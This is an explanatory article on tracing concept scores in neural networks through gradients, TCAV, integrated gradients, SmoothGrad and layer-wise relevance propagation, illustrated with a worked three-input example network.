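# Tracing a Concept's Evidence: Relevance Back-Propagation and Perturbation-Based Attribution

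## What does it mean to ask where a concept's evidence comes from?

Relevance back-propagation and perturbation-based attribution are two ways of tracing a number computed by a neural network to its sources. The number may be the network's final output, such as its score for the class "car". It may also be the score of a concept detector, which is a small function, attached to the network or found inside it, whose value rises when the input contains something like a wheel. An attribution gives each possible source a number for how much it contributed to the chosen score. Backward methods compute these numbers by passing a signal from the score back through the network. Perturbation methods remove or replace a possible source, run the network again and measure the change in the score.

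A neural network computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations. For one photograph, a layer of m units produces m activations, which are the coordinates of a point in the layer's m-dimensional activation space. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights (a filter) at every position, so each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector of activations per token.

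A concept is a nameable property or an interpretable learned feature that a network's activations represent. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of work on image networks, lists scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The interesting concepts are mostly ones the network never had to output. For example, a classifier with a class for cars but none for wheels may still contain a wheel detector. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes edge and curve detectors in the early layers of image networks and wheel detectors in later ones. It also describes a car neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. This neuron draws on wheel features in the lower part of its field of view and window features in the upper part.

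### Building a wheel detector

When no single unit tracks wheels, an analyst can fit a detector from examples. The standard method comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). The analyst collects photographs of wheels and a set of random photographs; for some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the wheel side, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

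The classifier computes a concept score, v · a, where a is the vector of activations for a new image and v is the CAV. This dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives the general form of the yes-or-no answer as v · a > t, where t is a threshold. Any such function from one layer's activations to a statement about a concept is a concept model. It should be simple, since a complicated one would itself need explaining.

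The fitted vector depends on more than the concept. Kim and colleagues note that even two random sets of images will yield a CAV, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep only concepts whose test results are consistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) identifies two causes of variation, the random examples drawn and the randomness of classifier training, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector. Rabold and colleagues average several fitted vectors, after scaling them to equal length so that long ones do not dominate. Averaging does not fix the faults that *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes. A CAV can be entangled with another concept, can depend on where in the image the concept appears, and may have no counterpart with the same effect in another layer. An attribution for "the wheel score" therefore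 applies to one fitted vector at one layer, and a second fit could have somewhat different sources.

The simplest alternative to a CAV is a single channel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without object labels. One of its channels, unit 150, detects airplanes. Thresholding the unit's peak activation separated airplane classes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Channel labels need some caution, though. In the same work, a unit could count as matching a concept if its most active regions overlapped the concept's regions by as little as 4% (the shared area divided by the combined area), a threshold that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises as surprisingly low. Unit 150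 reached 9.0%. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that is active for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a high activation there does not identify which concept is present.

In a concept-bottleneck model, the designers train each unit of one layer to match a named concept, and the later layers compute the output from those units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network, trained without concept labels, that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units out of a large set. Each unit has a direction in activation space that a person may be able to name afterwards. For language models, the usual detector is a probe, a classifier that predicts a property such as the tense of a sentence from activations. A linear probe and a CAV are the same kind of object. When tracing evidence, it matters whether the detector belongs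 to the network. Channels and bottleneck units feed the layers above them, whereas an analyst adds CAVs, probes and SAE features to a network that would run identically without them.

### Three questions about one score

Suppose a photograph of a parked car gets a high wheel score, and we want to know which inputs raised it. The pixels of the tyres are the obvious candidates, but the road under the car may also have contributed, because most photographs of wheels contain some road and the classifier learned only from those photographs. Kim and colleagues found that when they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first.

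One can also ask which earlier concepts raised the score, such as curves, spokes, or a dark ring around a bright centre. The answer is then a set of concepts instead of a map of pixels, and a person can check it against their idea of a wheel. Finally, one can ask how much the wheel concept contributed to the network's output, "car". Kim and colleagues introduced their vectors for TCAV, a test that addresses this last question.

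Schwalbe's review treats input-to-concept, concept-to-concept and concept-to-output attribution as three separate kinds of analysis. A wheel score could depend entirely on tyres yet have no effect on the output "car", or it could depend on asphalt and have a large effect. Tracing the score back to its inputs cannot show whether it affects the output, because the trace starts at the concept and covers only the layers below it.

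### Readable and used

A classifier may be able to read a concept from a layer even if the network doesn't use that concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They made a version of the training data with every sentence in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained a small classifier to tell present from past using the network's sentence vectors. For one architecture, the classifier reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network had learned from a same-sized sample of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same architecture started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to 61.4%, still above chance.

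The result is not so odd, because activations are computed from the input, and information in the input tends to persist unless some step discards it. Ordinary training does not penalise leftover information that does no harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

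A probe can read a concept accurately where the network doesn't use it, and poorly where it does. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black shapes and compared what probes could read with what the network used. To find out what it used, they copied activations from the run on one image into the run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed to match. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches' activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but copying their activations could change the prediction. A poor probe result therefore does not prove that a layer is irrelevant. However, the network and images were very simple, and Huang and Chang call their account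 of the mechanism preliminary.

Part of the problem lies in how analysts fit the detector. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that a linear regression probe gives to each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes along which the data vary):

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With λ = 0, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a small accidental covariance. In the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years, then swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people's prompts. The unpenalised probe had the lower prediction error on the data used to fit it (0.067 against 0.251), but swapping along its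 direction left the model's error about the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction chosen purely for its effect under such swaps reached 6.4, so the penalised probe, though less accurate, came much closer to what the model uses.

Even a probe whose direction affects behaviour can give weight to features that have little effect on that behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed one such probe, for truth, into SAE features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features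 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, although it moved the probe's score more. Tracing the probe to those features would therefore accurately explain its score but reveal little about the model's answer.

Networks do use some of their detectors. Bau and colleagues set to zero the four units that mattered most for recognizing the scene "ski resort". These units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The drop is evidence that the network used these units, which could not be learned from the concept labels without changing the activations and observing the output.

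### Which methods a concept model allows

According to Schwalbe's review, if gradients can pass through a concept model, an analyst can attribute its score to sources (inputs or earlier concepts) by relevance back-propagation or by sensitivity. Otherwise the analyst has to use perturbation. Sensitivity is the rate at which the score changes when a source changes slightly, and a gradient is the list of those rates. Relevance is the share of the score that a propagation rule assigns to a source.

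A linear concept model satisfies the condition trivially. Its score v · a changes at the rate v_j when activation a_j changes, so the concept model acts as one more layer on top of the network, and a backward pass can start from it.

K-means, a common clustering method, represents each group of activation vectors by its centre and gives a new input the label of the nearest centre. A slight change in the activations almost never changes the label, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the borders between groups. Decision trees compare activations with a series of thresholds, so their output also changes in steps. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports using tree-based probes on networks that model molecules, and finds that the trees were expressive enough to reconstruct a signal the researchers had removed from the representations. (These trees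 were "gradient-boosted", but the name refers to how they are trained.) The older review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises the same concern about complex probes in general, that they may infer features the network does not use.

Users of a closed model cannot run a backward pass, even though the model may be differentiable. *UNBOX* (2026) deals with vision models that outsiders can reach only through an online service, without access to weights, gradients or activations. *PromptExp* (2024) covers language models and includes a gradient-based method that needs the whole network, as well as two perturbation methods that need only the output text. Schwalbe describes a workaround in which an open concept-bottleneck model is trained to imitate the closed one. This makes gradients available, but they belong to the imitator rather than the original model.

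The rule needs some care in use. What counts is the form of the score, and the same algorithm may offer more than one. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, replace the k-means label with a measure of how securely an input belongs to its cluster. Let μ_c be the centre of that cluster and μ_k the centre of a rival. The squared distance to the rival minus the squared distance to the cluster's own centre is

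2(μ_c − μ_k) · a + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squared activations cancel, leaving a linear function of a. The cluster score is a smoothed minimum over all competing clusters. The clustering therefore becomes two extra network layers, without retraining, and relevance propagation can be applied through them. Schwalbe also cites a poor example for the perturbation half of the rule, CHAIN, which the review later describes as taking the partial derivative of one concept's output along an earlier concept's vector.

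An analyst can perturb any model that accepts a new input, including one with excellent gradients. Schwalbe mentions work that used both gradient-based and perturbation-based heatmaps to locate a linear detector's concepts in images. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) notes that local perturbation requires no model parameters. However, if the model returns only a hard label, the output doesn't change until a perturbation is big enough to cross a decision boundary. Users of a closed interface also can't alter internal activations, so they can't directly test concepts earlier in the network.

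### A small network

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the methods easier to compare. It has three inputs, x = (2, 1, 1), two earlier concepts, h1 and h2, and one concept score, s. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3) = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2
- s = 2h1 + h2 = 2 + 2 = 4

We can think of s as the wheel score and of the earlier concepts h1 and h2 as detectors for spokes and a round outline. The concept model is linear, with the vector (2, 1) as its CAV, so gradients can pass through it and both backward and perturbation methods work. The input x2 enters h1 with a minus sign and h2 with a plus sign. We want to explain the score of 4, first in terms of h1 and h2 and then in terms of the three inputs.

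## What does a gradient reveal about a concept's sources?

The gradient of the wheel score lists the rate at which the score changes with each earlier concept. In the small network, the score is s = 2h1 + h2, so its gradient is the CAV, (2, 1).

To get from there to the inputs, we multiply the rates along each route from an input to the score and add up the routes:

- x1 acts only through h1: 2 × 1 = 2
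- x2 acts through h1 and h2: 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1
- x3 acts only through h2: 1 × 1 = 1

The gradient for the inputs is therefore (2, −1, 1). In a network of any size, where the concept model gives activation a_j the weight v_j, the same chain rule reads

∂s/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j × ∂a_j/∂x_i

A backward pass starts with the weights v at the concept's layer and works down one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's rates. An active ReLU passes the signal on unchanged, and an inactive one blocks it. A single pass gives the rates for all inputs, even thousands of pixels.

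These rates hold only near this input. If x1 rose from 2 to 2.1, the score would rise from 4 to 4.2. The −1 for x2 combines two effects: raising x2 by one unit lowers the score by 2 through the spoke detector and raises it by 1 through the outline detector. At the input (1, 2, 1), the spoke detector is inactive and the gradient becomes (0, 1, 1), so a higher x2 would raise the score there instead of lowering it.

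### From rates to shares of the score

The three rates don't divide up the score of 4. To get shares, we can borrow a habit from linear models, where the contribution of an input is its coefficient multiplied by its value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the corresponding product for a neural network, gradient times input, a reasonable starting point:

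x_i × ∂s/∂x_i

For the small network this gives (4, −1, 1), which adds up to 4. The product always gives an input of zero a share of zero, which is a problem in images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image format stores black as 0, the ball never appears on the map.

A more serious problem is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A wheel detector could behave like this if one clearly visible tyre were enough to bring it to its maximum output. In a photograph with two such tyres, both methods would then give neither tyre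 any credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a whole path instead of at its end. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for absence, and moves from it to the actual input x in a straight line. At each small step the analyst computes the gradient. The average gradient for each input, multiplied by the distance that input has moved, is its attribution:

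IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the path length is 2, so the attribution to x is 1, which equals the total change in the function.

The attributions always add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends. Analysts can also use completeness to check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation system. Completeness does not show that the total has been divided correctly, because many other divisions have the same total.

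The baseline determines which change the analyst is explaining. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero word vectors. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because an image with tiny, deliberately misleading alterations can also score near zero, and the attributions would then partly describe those alterations. Concept scores need extra care because a wheel detector, for example, may not give a black image a score of zero. If it gives 1.5, integrated gradients divides up only the part of the input's score above 1.5.

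In the small network, both ReLUs stay active along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1). The gradient is therefore constant, so integrated gradients and gradient times input agree. This agreement holds for any ReLU network without added constants, but most real networks have them. If the baseline is (1, 1, 1), a uniform grey instead of black, only x1 changes along the path, so it receives all the attribution.

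| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Points of score gained per unit of increase in each input |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Each input's value times its rate, as if the network were linear |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | Shares of the rise in the score from 0 to 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Shares of the rise in the score from 2 to 4 |

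Sundararajan and colleagues support the choice of a straight path with a proof that, among methods that follow a single path, only this one always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that this and later uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still depends on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example where reasonable methods differ. For the function min(x1, x2), with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole result because x1 is the smaller value all along the path. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half the credit. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

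Relevance propagation, the subject of the next section, is also meant to compute shares. It avoids the flat-slope problem by replacing the derivative with a different rule.

### Grainy maps and smoothing

Maps of the raw gradient look grainy on photographs, with scattered bright pixels that have no obvious connection to the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed an image by a small amount in a random direction, ending with one that people could not tell from the original. The classifier gave the correct label throughout, but its derivatives with respect to the colour values of a single pixel changed considerably.

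Their method, SmoothGrad, averages over such fluctuations. The analyst adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, and repeats this n times:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇s(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues had the best results with σ at 10% to 20% of the input's range, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. The noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such samples make up as much as 12.6% of the total, and adjusts the noise to avoid them.

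In the small network with σ = 0.5, about 8% of the noisy copies have x1 below x2, which switches off the spoke detector. With many samples, the average gradient approaches (1.84, −0.85, 1.00) instead of (2, −1, 1). These values are the exact gradient of a blurred version of the score function, not of the score function the network computes.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, build on this point. They argue that the grain reflects the network rather than an error in the gradient, because ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They measure a map's grain by its expected frequency, an average that is higher when more of the map's variation is at a fine scale. They then measure how far a smoothing method shifts this average from its value for the raw gradient, as a proxy for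 the "explanation gap" between the network and the smoother function that the method in effect explains.

For a ReLU network trained on a small set of photographs, the expected frequency (in units of one ten-thousandth) was 0.390 for the raw gradient and 0.286 for SmoothGrad, a gap of 0.104. It was 0.396 for integrated gradients, so that method corrects for saturation but does not reduce the grain. Mehrpanah and colleagues then trained a network of the same design with a rounded version of ReLU. Its raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed this by only 0.005. The gap was also much smaller in two large pretrained networks, at 0.017 for a convolutional network and 0.001 for a transformer.

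This is good evidence that the grain comes largely from the network's design. The gap is a weaker measure of faithfulness because it compares one summary number per map, so two maps that highlight different objects could have a gap of zero. The raw gradient also gets a perfect result by definition, even where saturation makes it useless for dividing up a score. Rounding the ReLUs means training a different network, which doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

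### The output along a concept's direction

The same derivative can connect a concept to the output above it. Let F_k(a) be the network's score for class k as a function of the activations a at the concept's layer, and let v be the CAV, scaled to length 1. Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity of the class to the concept as the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move along v:

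S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [F_k(a + εv) − F_k(a)] / ε = ∇F_k(a) · v

They compute S for every image of the class and report the fraction for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that, for 90% of the zebra photographs, moving the activation slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra score. It does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the zebra score. The formula for S does not include the concept score v · a, so an image with no visible stripes can also have a positive S.

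Kim and colleagues use a two-sided t-test to judge whether a concept's results are consistent across the repeated training runs. Each run gives one TCAV score, and the test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has no consistent effect. They use a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

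Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly what the answer should be. They printed captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the captions were wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to see whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores followed these results closely. For cucumbers, the score for the picture concept and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients maps from two of the networks. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pixel attributions may still have been correct, since this experiment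 tested what people could learn from looking at them.

### What the sign count loses

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S. Suppose four images have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −2. The TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that the concept supports the class, but the average sensitivity is −0.425. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a concept whose effect has saturated can look like one that opposes the class. (Taking a finite step along the CAV, a perturbation method, can get past the flat region.)

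Counting signs also makes the score unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and that the variance of S falls at the same rate. But the TCAV score may keep varying however large N is if some images have a sensitivity of zero, because the slightest change in the CAV can make their sensitivity positive or negative. An analyst might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs helps, but if the total number of examples is fixed, more runs leave fewer examples for each CAV, which makes each CAV noisier.

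*α-TCAV* replaces the yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but one near zero counts as about 1/2. α sets the steepness of the curve, and as it grows, the score approaches the original TCAV score. If the sensitivities are normally distributed, one choice of α gives a score with the same average as the multi-run score and no more variance, using a single CAV fitted to all the examples. Another choice turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

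These soft votes still give a number between 0 and 1. Schwalbe describes an alternative by Graziani and colleagues that keeps the size of the effect. It divides the average sensitivity over the class by the standard deviation of those sensitivities, then multiplies this by R², a measure of how well the concept model fits its data. A concept that the layer represents poorly therefore cannot score high just because its vector points in an influential direction.

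### A later concept along an earlier one

In the formula for S, F doesn't have to be a class score. If c(a) is the score of a later concept as a function of an earlier layer's activations, and t is the direction of an earlier concept, then ∇c(a) · t is the sensitivity of the later concept to the earlier one. *CHAIN* (Wang, Cui and Wang, 2020) defines this quantity. In the small network, the gradient of the wheel score at the earlier layer is (2, 1), so the sensitivity is 2 for the spokes direction (1, 0) and 1 for the outline direction (0, 1). If the analyst's vector for spokes were tilted towards the outline, say (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 2.2, more than for spokes alone. The sensitivity computed from an entangled vector can therefore include sensitivity to a concept the vector wasn't meant to represent.

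Wang and colleagues applied this to a network that classifies scenes. They matched five of its layers, from the output downward, with scenes, objects, parts, materials and colours, and fitted a direction for each concept at its layer. For a photograph of a pasture, the method traced the scene to house, grass and fence. It also traced a horse to a torso, the torso to skin, and the skin to the colour orange.

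However, Wang and colleagues estimate the gradient without a backward pass. They switch off various sets of channels in the earlier layer, record the later concept's score each time, and fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the channels left on. The regression emphasises runs with few channels off and favours solutions with few nonzero weights. They then assume that the fitted weights approximate the gradient. Both of Schwalbe's descriptions of CHAIN therefore fit, because its scores are defined as derivatives but estimated by perturbation. The fitted weights could differ considerably from the gradient where the network is far from linear, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and switching off a channel is a large one.

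### Concepts that are not straight directions

A CAV represents a concept as a single direction for every input. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption. Their concept model g can be any differentiable function, and in practice they fine-tune some layers of a copy of the classifier to predict the concept.

The aim is to find how fast the output F changes as the concept g changes. The difficulty is that many different changes to the activations would raise g by the same small amount, and each could affect F differently. Bai and colleagues choose the smallest such change, which points along the gradient of g. To raise g by one unit at the current rate, its size must be ∇g/‖∇g‖². The resulting change in the output is

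CG(x) = ∇g · ∇F / ‖∇g‖²

If g is linear with weight vector v, this becomes v · ∇F / ‖v‖². TCAV divides by ‖v‖ instead, so the two methods' results always have the same sign but can differ in size. In an example from Bai and colleagues, y = 0.1x₀ + x₁ and the two concepts are x₀ and x₁, so the second should count ten times as much as the first. If a hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size, TCAV's sensitivities at that layer are 10 and 1, which is the wrong order, while Concept Gradient gives the correct values of 0.1 and 1.

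A general version of the formula handles several concepts jointly, replacing the division with a matrix pseudo-inverse. It measures the effect of each concept with the others held fixed, which can produce odd results when concepts overlap. For example, let y = x₀ + x₁, with concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Then y = −9c₀ + 10c₁, so c₀ gets a value of −9 even though y rises with x₀, because raising c₀ with c₁ fixed requires x₁ to fall by ten times as much. Treating the concepts separately gives 1 for c₀ and about 1.09 for c₁.

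In a synthetic test where the concepts were sine waves of the inputs and the true rates were known, Concept Gradient had a squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for the best CAV layer. This directly supports the method where a straight direction fits badly. Bai and colleagues also used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. They ranked the attributes by importance to the classifier and measured what share of the bird's labelled attributes were in the top 30. For the classifier Inception v3, the share was 98% with Concept Gradient and 73% with TCAV. A different scaling made almost no difference, but the joint version reached only 31%.

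The bird result is harder to interpret, because the labels record which attributes a bird has, and these may not be the ones the classifier used. A method that ignored the classifier and just listed the attributes its detectors found in the photograph would also do well. Bai and colleagues warn that if a layer contains redundant information, the concept model and the classifier may draw on different parts of it, and their gradients will then be misaligned. They recommend using the latest layer from which the concept model can still predict the concept at full accuracy, because earlier layers hold more information that the classifier later discards.

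## How does relevance propagation divide a score among its sources?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the whole score and divides it among the network's units one layer at a time. Each unit's share is its relevance, which LRP then divides among the units that feed it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

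Let a_i be the activation of a lower unit i, and w_ij the weight of its connection to a higher unit j. Unit i contributes z_ij = a_i × w_ij to unit j. The total z_j is the sum of all such contributions plus the unit's bias, a constant that it adds for every input. The basic step is

R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

A unit usually feeds several others, so its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each:

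R_i = Σ_j R(i from j)

Without a bias, the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Like completeness in integrated gradients, conservation fixes the sum of the shares but not how the score is divided among them. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier. If each input's share is based on the absolute size of its contribution, the shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score. Evidence against a wheel would then count as evidence for one. The basic LRP step avoids this by giving a negative fraction to any contribution that opposes the unit's total.

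In the small network, the spoke and outline detectors contribute 2 × 1 and 1 × 2 to the wheel score of 4, so each has a relevance of 2. The next step divides these amounts among the inputs:

- The spoke detector's total is 2 − 1 = 1. It gives x1 a relevance of (2/1) × 2 = 4 and x2 a relevance of (−1/1) × 2 = −2.
- The outline detector's total is 1 + 1 = 2. It gives x2 and x3 a relevance of (1/2) × 2 = 1 each.

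The result is (4, −1, 1), which sums to 4. The input x1 receives twice the relevance of the spoke detector it feeds, and the negative share of x2 offsets the excess. If two large contributions nearly cancelled, z_j would be close to zero and both shares would be very large.

### The basic rule and the gradient

Gradient times input gave the same three numbers. This is no accident, as a short argument shows. Suppose that in some layer every unit's relevance is its activation times the slope of the score:

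R_j = a_j × ∂s/∂a_j

This holds at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and the slope is 1. An active ReLU outputs its total, so a_j = z_j, and the basic step becomes

R(i from j) = (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × z_j × ∂s/∂a_j = a_i × w_ij × ∂s/∂a_j

An inactive ReLU has no relevance to pass on. By the chain rule, summing the relevance that unit i receives from all j gives a_i × ∂s/∂a_i, so relevance also equals activation times gradient one layer down, and eventually at the inputs.

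This equality still holds if biases keep their share, but the inputs then no longer account for the whole score. If the spoke detector were ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), it would output 2, and the wheel score would be 6. The inputs would still receive (4, −1, 1), and the bias would receive the remaining 2. Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an extra unit whose activation is always 1, which formally preserves the total. Some analysts instead divide the bias's share equally among the inputs. The inputs' shares then add up to the whole score, but they include credit for a constant the inputs did not affect.

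The basic rule therefore has the same difficulty with saturation in ReLU networks. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs zero, so the bias receives all the relevance and x receives none. LRP differs from the gradient where the activation function flattens out. An S-shaped unit near its maximum has a slope close to zero, which almost blocks the gradient, but LRP still passes the unit's full relevance on to its contributions. Because this step uses only activations and weights, it also works for activation functions without a derivative.

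### Rules that favour some contributions

The other common rules change the fraction. In the table, a raised plus sign means "this number if positive, otherwise zero", and a raised minus sign means "this number if negative, otherwise zero". A bias counts as one more source in the sums. The uses come from *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues.

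| Rule | Fraction of R_j that source i receives | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | z_ij / z_j | Simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network |
| ε-rule | z_ij / (z_j + ε), where ε has the sign of z_j | Fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional layers |
| γ-rule | a_i(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k(w_kj + γw_kj⁺) | Convolutional layers |
| αβ-rule | αz_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − βz_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻, with α − β = 1 | Convolutional layers |

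The ε-rule prevents division by zero. It also removes relevance from units whose contributions are weak or contradictory, since ε is then large compared with the total. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, and the αβ-rule separates positive from negative contributions and fixes the balance between them. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The γ-rule approaches this α1β0-rule as γ grows.

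Samek and colleagues recommend favouring positive contributions in convolutional layers because each pixel's positive and negative effects are hard to separate there. In a deep network, the 0-rule follows the gradient closely enough to produce the same grainy maps.

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 1 | 4 |
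| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |
| α1β0-rule | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the α1β0-rule, the spoke detector passes its whole relevance of 2 to x1, because x2 contributes negatively to it. The input x2 receives only 1, from the outline detector, so its relevance changes from −1 to 1. The γ-rule moves gradually between these two results, and the relevance of x2 crosses zero at γ = 0.5. The sign of that relevance therefore depends on the analyst's setting as well as on the network.

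A positive value means something different under each rule. Under the 0-rule, a positive value for a positive input means that a slight increase in that input would raise the score. Under the α1β0-rule, it means only that the input supports the score along at least one route. The rule ignores opposing routes, so an input that only opposes the score gets zero, the same value as an input with no effect. Here the rule gives x2 and x3 equal values, although setting x2 to zero would raise the wheel score to 5 and setting x3 to zero would lower it to 3. Under the γ-rule, which falls between these two, a positive value means that the input's support outweighs its opposition after the rule has enlarged the support.

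Each LRP rule implicitly sets a baseline. Samek and colleagues explain this through deep Taylor decomposition, which treats each propagation step as a linear approximation of one unit around a reference point. For the 0-rule, all the lower activations are zero at the reference point. The ε-rule moves that point slightly towards the actual activations, and the γ-rule finds its reference point by lowering activations with positive weights faster than the rest. By choosing a rule, the analyst therefore also chooses what counts as absence at each unit.

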